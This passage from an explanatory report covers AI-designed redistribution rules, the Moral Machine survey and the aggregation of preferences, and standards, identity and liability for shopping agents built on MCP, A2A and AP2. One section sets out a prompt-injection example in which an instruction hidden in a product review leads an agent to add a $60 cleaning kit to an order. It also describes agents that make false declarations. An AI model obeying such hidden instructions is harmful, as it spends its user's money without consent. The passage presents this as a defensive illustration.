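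This time the researchers trained the AI planner to maximise the total that players kept (the sum from the first table). Players kept about two and a half times as much as under the proportional rule, and their shares were more equal. The planner cut off people who returned too little, usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full.

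The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. If R is the size of the pool, the planner divides a fraction w of it equally and the rest according to what each player last returned, where

w = (R / 200)²²

When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units, the rule divides only about a third of the pool equally, and at 180, about a tenth.

A later version of the AI planner produced a higher total than this simple rule, but people who played under the simple rule rated it as fairer and were more willing to play again. The researchers had explained the simple rule to players but told them only the AI planner's goal, so the explanation may account for some of the preference. Koster and colleagues suggest using AI in this way, to find ideas that people can turn into simpler rules.

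A method called HCMD-zero reduces the researchers' influence on the result. It starts with a random rule rather than rules from political philosophy, collects votes, trains a better rule and repeats. Tacchetti and colleagues report that after about seven rounds it produced a rule that was more popular than strong rules designed by people. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the research to networks, where each person shares only with neighbours. It studies whether a planner can still keep cooperation going when each person is also a small resource pool.

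### What different countries want from driverless cars

People disagree about whose life a machine should save, just as players in the investment game disagreed about coins. On the Moral Machine, a website built at MIT, visitors chose what a driverless car should do if it could not avoid killing somebody. Each visitor saw 13 dilemmas with two choices, such as hitting a barrier and killing the passengers or swerving into pedestrians. The site had collected nearly 40 million data points by the time Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022).

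Around the world, visitors tended to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia than in one that included much of Latin America. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A car company that followed public opinion would therefore need different rules in different countries, or have to overrule the public in some of them.

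Public opinion can also conflict with official ethics rules. A German government commission had ruled out choosing between people by personal features such as age, and *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) notes that the survey's results contradicted the commission's guidelines.

The survey's method has several weaknesses. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) warns that the survey may exaggerate some preferences because it lacked a neutral option, which many people choose when similar dilemmas offer one. The dilemmas also assumed that the car had certain information about who everyone was and who would die, which no real car has. Visitors to the website chose whether to take part, so they did not represent their countries, and some differences between countries may reflect who found the site.

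The survey did not ask about race, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that this omits a widespread bias. If the survey had found that people preferred to save their own ethnic group, designers would have had to reject the finding on moral grounds, so they need some standard besides popularity to decide which preferences a car should follow.

Later researchers proposed averaging people's priorities into a single set for the car. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what this does to a minority. Suppose 30% of people share one set of priorities and 70% another. In their model, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes when the two groups disagree more often. It wins about 26% of disputes if the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas, but only about 13% if they disagree about five in six.

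Groups can also exaggerate their priorities to pull the average their way. Feffer and colleagues prove that when neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. An alternative is to pick one person at random for each decision and follow that person's priorities. The minority would then win 30% of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying. The investment game used the same kind of lottery, but a lottery is harder to defend for deciding whom a car should hit.

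### Objections to choosing a rule by vote

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority could vote for an unjust rule under their method. They argue that this danger is less acute in their game because the poorer players outnumber the richer one, as in most real societies. They also suggest adding protection for minorities to the system's goal, much as many countries protect them by law.

The first reply covers only the kind of inequality the experiments tested. Every group had one head and three tails, so none had three players with 10 coins and one with 2. In such a group, the majority might prefer a rule that gave the poor player very little. The second reply is more promising, but somebody would have to decide how much protection to add. That brings back the choice between welfare measures, which the vote was supposed to avoid.

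The game also differs greatly from a tax system. Players in Britain and the United States earned up to £8 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes. They received their coins at random, and might have been less willing to share money they had worked for. They learned each rule by playing under it, and might have voted differently if they had read a description instead. They might also have preferred human referees had they known whether a person or an AI was making the decisions. Koster and colleagues say the last two points are open questions. They present the method as a way to develop policies, and would leave elected representatives to decide whether to adopt them.

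Voting in the game was free, but voting in real life takes time and sometimes money. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) tests the effect of charging for votes in groups of five people who vote in each of 25 rounds on how to share a common fund. In some groups, a vote costs 1 or 3 of the 10 units each player receives per round. If the charge deters the players with the least to spare, a system trained on the votes will learn only what the other players want.

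The objection about people outside the electorate is harder to answer. Oliver Hauser, one of the 2022 study's researchers, said the method "ensures that humans remain ‘in the loop’" (University of Exeter, 2022), but the only humans in the loop were the players. This did no harm in the game, because the researchers supplied the coins and the result affected nobody else. Elsewhere it could. If two firms voted on whether to collude against their customers, both would vote in favour, and the customers would have no vote.

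Tacchetti and colleagues recognise that researchers have to decide whose preferences to collect, and suggest carefully choosing the people affected or using machine learning to help select representatives without bias. They also point out that votes alone leave out much of democracy, including public debate, institutions and leadership. Better sampling would include some of the missing customers and pedestrians, but it can't include people who have not been born, who may be most affected by a rule for a fishery or the climate.

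## Common standards for software agents of different companies

The players in DeepMind's investment game could choose a rule by vote because the researchers ran the game and applied the rule, but nobody runs the open internet that way. One company's shopping agent may have to deal with another company's sales agent, on behalf of a buyer and a seller who know nothing about each other. Companies have quickly agreed on how such agents should exchange messages, but not on who pays when an agent does harm.

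### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy size 39 hiking boots for at most $150. Her agent finds a shop, agrees with the shop's agent on a pair for $140, and pays. Each step has different requirements.

| Stage | What could go wrong | What the two sides need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the shop | A fraudster's agent poses as the shop's | Identity: proof of who operates each agent |
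| Placing the order | Her agent orders something she never wanted | Permission: a limit that the shop can check |
| Paying | The shop charges $190 | Payment: approval for this shop and this amount |
| After the order | She denies having asked for the boots | Records: a log that neither side can alter |
| Delivery | The boots are size 41 | Redress: a refund, and somebody who has to pay it |

The purchase can go wrong even if the shop is honest. Agents based on language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they read, an attack called prompt injection. Somebody could hide an instruction in a product review for visiting agents to add a $60 cleaning kit to the basket. If the woman has given the agent her own password, the shop's records will show that she ordered the kit herself. If the agent instead carries a digital pass good for one order of up to $150, the shop's system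 will refuse the order because the kit brings it to $200.

### What the protocols specify

A protocol is an agreed format for messages and the order in which they are sent. This purchase could involve three of them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as the woman's calendar or the shop's stock list. MCP relies mainly on an older standard, OAuth, to handle permissions, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST. Under OAuth, a service issues a token, a digital pass that can give a program limited access without the user's password.

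The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how agents communicate with each other. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and hand over tasks without a person arranging it. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let an agent verify the identity behind another agent's card (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026).

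The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google Cloud and PayPal are using to extend A2A to shopping, handles approval of the payment. A related protocol, UCP, can use AP2 to capture cryptographic evidence that the user consented to the purchase. This evidence would help if the woman later denied ordering the boots, but it would not settle who has to take them back if they were the wrong size.

### Who governs the protocols and who uses them

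Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. On 17 August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, announced that A2A was joining MCP as one of its projects.

The Agentic AI Foundation argues that direct competitors will build on a protocol only if none of them controls it. This is a good argument for a neutral host, but neutrality between companies does not give their customers a say. The foundation announced 18 new Gold Members in February, including American Express, JPMorgan Chase and Huawei (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Four more, including the payments company Stripe, joined by May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). Some government organisations also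 joined in a lower tier, but none of the 22 new Gold Members represents shoppers.

It is hard to tell how much anyone uses these protocols. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A, up from about 50 a year earlier, and more than 60 that support AP2. But a company can support a standard without any of its customers' agents using it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud services, which makes it easy to adopt but doesn't show how many customers use it.

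The foundation's best example of real use is on phones. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps on its HarmonyOS system. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to Huawei's and other phone makers' assistants in the same way, so that a user can ask the assistant to start a call. Neither foundation gives figures for agents, messages or purchases, and both have an interest in making the protocol look successful.

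### Why a common format does not make agents behave well

A2A lets the shop's agent state that a pair of boots is waterproof in a form that the buyer's agent can read, but the format accepts false claims as well as true ones. A signed card shows who issued it, but the signature doesn't guarantee that the description is true or bind the agent to deliver what it offers. The drone companies' standard goes further and also determines which flight has to change when two plans conflict.

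The internet has long had this problem. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach, and any network can claim a route to any other. In 2008 an internet provider in Pakistan tried to block YouTube there and accidentally brought it down worldwide by sending out false routing information. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use this case as a warning in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, and add that networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version of the protocol.

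Agents could also declare how they will behave. Contributors to A2A are discussing a proposal to let agent cards state how an agent handles data, for example whether it uses the data for marketing. Johnson (2026), in *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems*, tested a filter based on such declarations with 50 simulated agents. Without the filter, the system sent 158 notifications, of which 78 broke a restriction on the data. The filter stopped all 78 and let the other 80 through.

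That result depends on agents telling the truth, as Johnson makes clear. A marketing agent that declared its purpose as scientific would get past a ban on marketing use. The filter enforces the declaration perfectly, but someone else has to detect false declarations and act on them.

### Tying actions to people, shaping dealings and undoing harm

Chan and colleagues propose "agent infrastructure", shared systems outside the agents that influence how they interact with others. They compare training an agent to behave well to teaching somebody to drive, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. A shop that deals with thousands of unfamiliar agents can't check how each was trained, so it needs infrastructure of this kind.

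The first job of this infrastructure is to tie an agent's actions to somebody who can answer for them. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding and compare it to a car's licence plate, which links the car to a person without displaying their name. A separate agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and history, because one copy of a model may be buying boots for one person while another commits fraud for someone else. An OAuth token works only at the service that issued it, but an agent ID could link an agent's conduct at several shops, or link helper agents to the agent that created them.

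An ID could also carry certificates, such as a statement that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions. These certificates are only as reliable as their issuers. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found websites displaying a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. Dubious websites have more to gain from a seal, so careless certification can attract the businesses it should exclude.

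Infrastructure can also shape how agents do business. A shop could give agents a separate entrance, with simpler pages and its own rules, and close it during an attack without turning away human customers. An oversight layer could stop the woman's agent before an unusual payment and ask her to approve it, but people stop reading such requests when they get too many. Agents could also use binding commitments, such as an escrow account that holds the $140 until the boots arrive.

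When something still goes wrong, the harm has to be detected and repaired. Chan and colleagues want agents as well as people to be able to report incidents, because nobody else may see what a program on a private computer did to the agents it met. They also propose rollbacks, which cancel or reverse an action, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. But nobody can reverse an injury that a robot caused, and a shop can't easily plan its stock if agents keep cancelling orders. Users may also watch their agents less carefully if somebody else bears the cost of mistakes, so Chan and colleagues suggest an insurance scheme in which users pay part of each loss.

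This last function is also the least developed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. This is unfortunate because rollbacks and oversight layers are useful even if only a few companies adopt them, whereas an agent ID is of little use until most shops recognise it.

### What identity costs in privacy

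The woman may not want every shop to know who she is. A shop usually needs to know only that somebody will pay and that it can reach that person if there is a dispute. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold identity information and reveal it only when needed, much as internet providers can give customer information to criminal investigators. Another option is a credential that proves a real person is responsible for the agent without revealing which person.

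Both options reduce the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it. An intermediary that stores the identities behind millions of agents is an obvious target for thieves. An attacker with a leaked record of an agent's activity could also see which websites it visits and plant hidden instructions there. Even the possibility of exposure can deter people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee whose agent sends evidence of wrongdoing to a journalist. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding won't suit every use. Requiring it for payments but not for reading public web pages would probably capture much of the benefit, since a false identity does the most direct financial damage in payments.

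### What standards cost small developers

A common message format helps small developers. Before A2A, companies had to write custom code for each pair of systems they wanted to connect. If 20 companies each have a different system, connecting every pair takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 separate connections. With one format, each company writes its own part once, for a total of 20. A newcomer then has to adopt one format instead of negotiating with 20 firms, most of them bigger.

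ID systems and certification may favour large companies. A large company could design an ID system that does not recognise its competitors' IDs, or require a certificate that costs the same for a two-person firm as for Google. Chan and colleagues warn that well-known companies can win even if a smaller rival's infrastructure is better, because people want to use the system that others already use. They compare this with online reviews, where a restaurant can't move its profile from Yelp to Google. The EU's Digital Markets Act has pushed some large platforms to work with competing services, but it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agents.

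Switching standards later would also be hard, as the slow repair of the Border Gateway Protocol shows. The case for early standards is therefore much stronger for message formats than for rules about whom to trust.

### What public authorities have done

Most of the official work on agent identity described here comes from NIST, which writes standards and guidelines but does not police companies. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its guidelines for agents as voluntary. Since an executive order of September 2026, NIST has called AI "super intelligence", so some of its newer documents refer to "SI agents".

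| Date in 2026 | What NIST published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Draft paper on agent identity and permission | Comments closed on 2 April |
| 17 February | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme launched |
| 27 August | Blog post on poor identity practices | Advice only |
| 15 September | Guidelines on protecting access tokens | Final |
| 27 October | Ten design principles for agent identity | Practical guide still to come |

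According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the February initiative has three parts: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. In their draft paper, Booth and colleagues asked how an agent could prove its authority and how its actions could be traced back to a person who approved them. They limited the first stage to agents inside organisations and left out external agents from untrusted sources. The boot purchase depends on such external agents, since neither side has reason to trust the other's agent.

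NIST received around 650 emailed responses and decided to look at consumer uses as well, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. In August, NIST drew on these comments for a post about identity practices that put agents at risk. A Japanese report on the post, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊*, explains that sharing a password with an agent makes it hard to establish who acted. It also describes one alternative to constant approval requests, where the user approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops an agent that leaves it. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting the tokens that give programs access to online services.

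*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) then set out ten principles. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. These principles would cover the first four rows of the table fairly well. But NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet fully meet all of them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The project is still collecting comments, according to the status on *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* from NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it.

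The EU's AI Act is binding, but Article 50(1), the provision Chan and colleagues cite, is about telling people when they are interacting with an AI system. They suggest that an agent ID could help companies comply. The duty would protect the woman if she chatted with the shop's agent herself. When her agent chats for her, no person takes part in the conversation, and a duty to inform people does not settle what the two agents must disclose to each other.

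### Who can be punished

A software agent owns no money or property, and it cannot be sued because it is not a legal person. A sanction therefore has to target its principal or developer, or cut off its access to a service.

Banning an agent may achieve little. Suppose a dishonest shop makes an extra $40 whenever its agent passes off cheap boots as good ones, and a marketplace bans the agent after ten complaints. The shop has gained $400 by then. If it can register a new agent for free, it will start again the next day, much as the lying robot in the lake could invent new names. The marketplace could require a deposit of more than $400 for each new agent, but this would also burden honest small shops. Or it could ban the company behind the agent, which would lose its future sales there. This would spare honest shops the deposit, but it works only if the marketplace can link the agent to the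 company.

Deciding who is responsible is harder when several people contributed to the harm. If hidden text makes the woman's agent buy the $60 cleaning kit, the attacker wrote the text, the developer built an agent that obeyed it, and the woman gave the agent access to her money. The attacker deserves the blame but may be impossible to find. Making the developer pay is practical because the developer can fix the fault for all users at once, while each user can only watch one agent, but it would be harder on a small developer than on a large one. Chan and colleagues point out that identity binding can show who was involved but doesn't settle how to divide liability.

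For now, credit card rules are a buyer's main protection in the United States, according to Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted by Biometric Update. Those rules let cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. They may fit less well when a cardholder authorised the software agent but not the particular purchase it made. A large body of law also covers people who act for others, such as estate agents, but it was written with human representatives in mind.

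Companies that sell agents to other businesses can divide responsibility by contract, but many apparently haven't done so clearly enough. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, where participants identified a need for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and incident reporting, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also noted that an AI system may respond differently when investigators repeat the same situation. This can make it difficult to prove what went wrong, so good records are especially important.

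### Amazon's attempt to exclude a shopping agent

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows that companies may contest the exclusion of their agents. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. In November 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep the agent out of its shop. Amazon claims that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. If so, Amazon could not reliably tell the agent from a person and therefore could not apply separate rules to it.

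Amazon sued Perplexity, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, from Amazon's site. On 4 August, an appeals court overturned the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to win under a federal law against computer hacking. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because Comet needs a user's direction to shop there. They also said a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

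On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August decision did not end the lawsuit, and it concerned access to a website, not responsibility for harm. If courts reasoned the same way about a bad purchase, they would hold the user responsible first. They might decide differently about an agent that shops for weeks on one general instruction, because its user directs it much less closely.

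The case also shows that a platform may exclude agents for reasons other than bad behaviour. Amazon says that Comet creates security risks. Perplexity says that Amazon wants to keep the agent out because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Both could be right, and a shopper cannot easily tell which reason matters more to Amazon. Lifting the ban on Perplexity does not require Amazon to serve its agent, so Amazon may still look for technical ways to keep it out.
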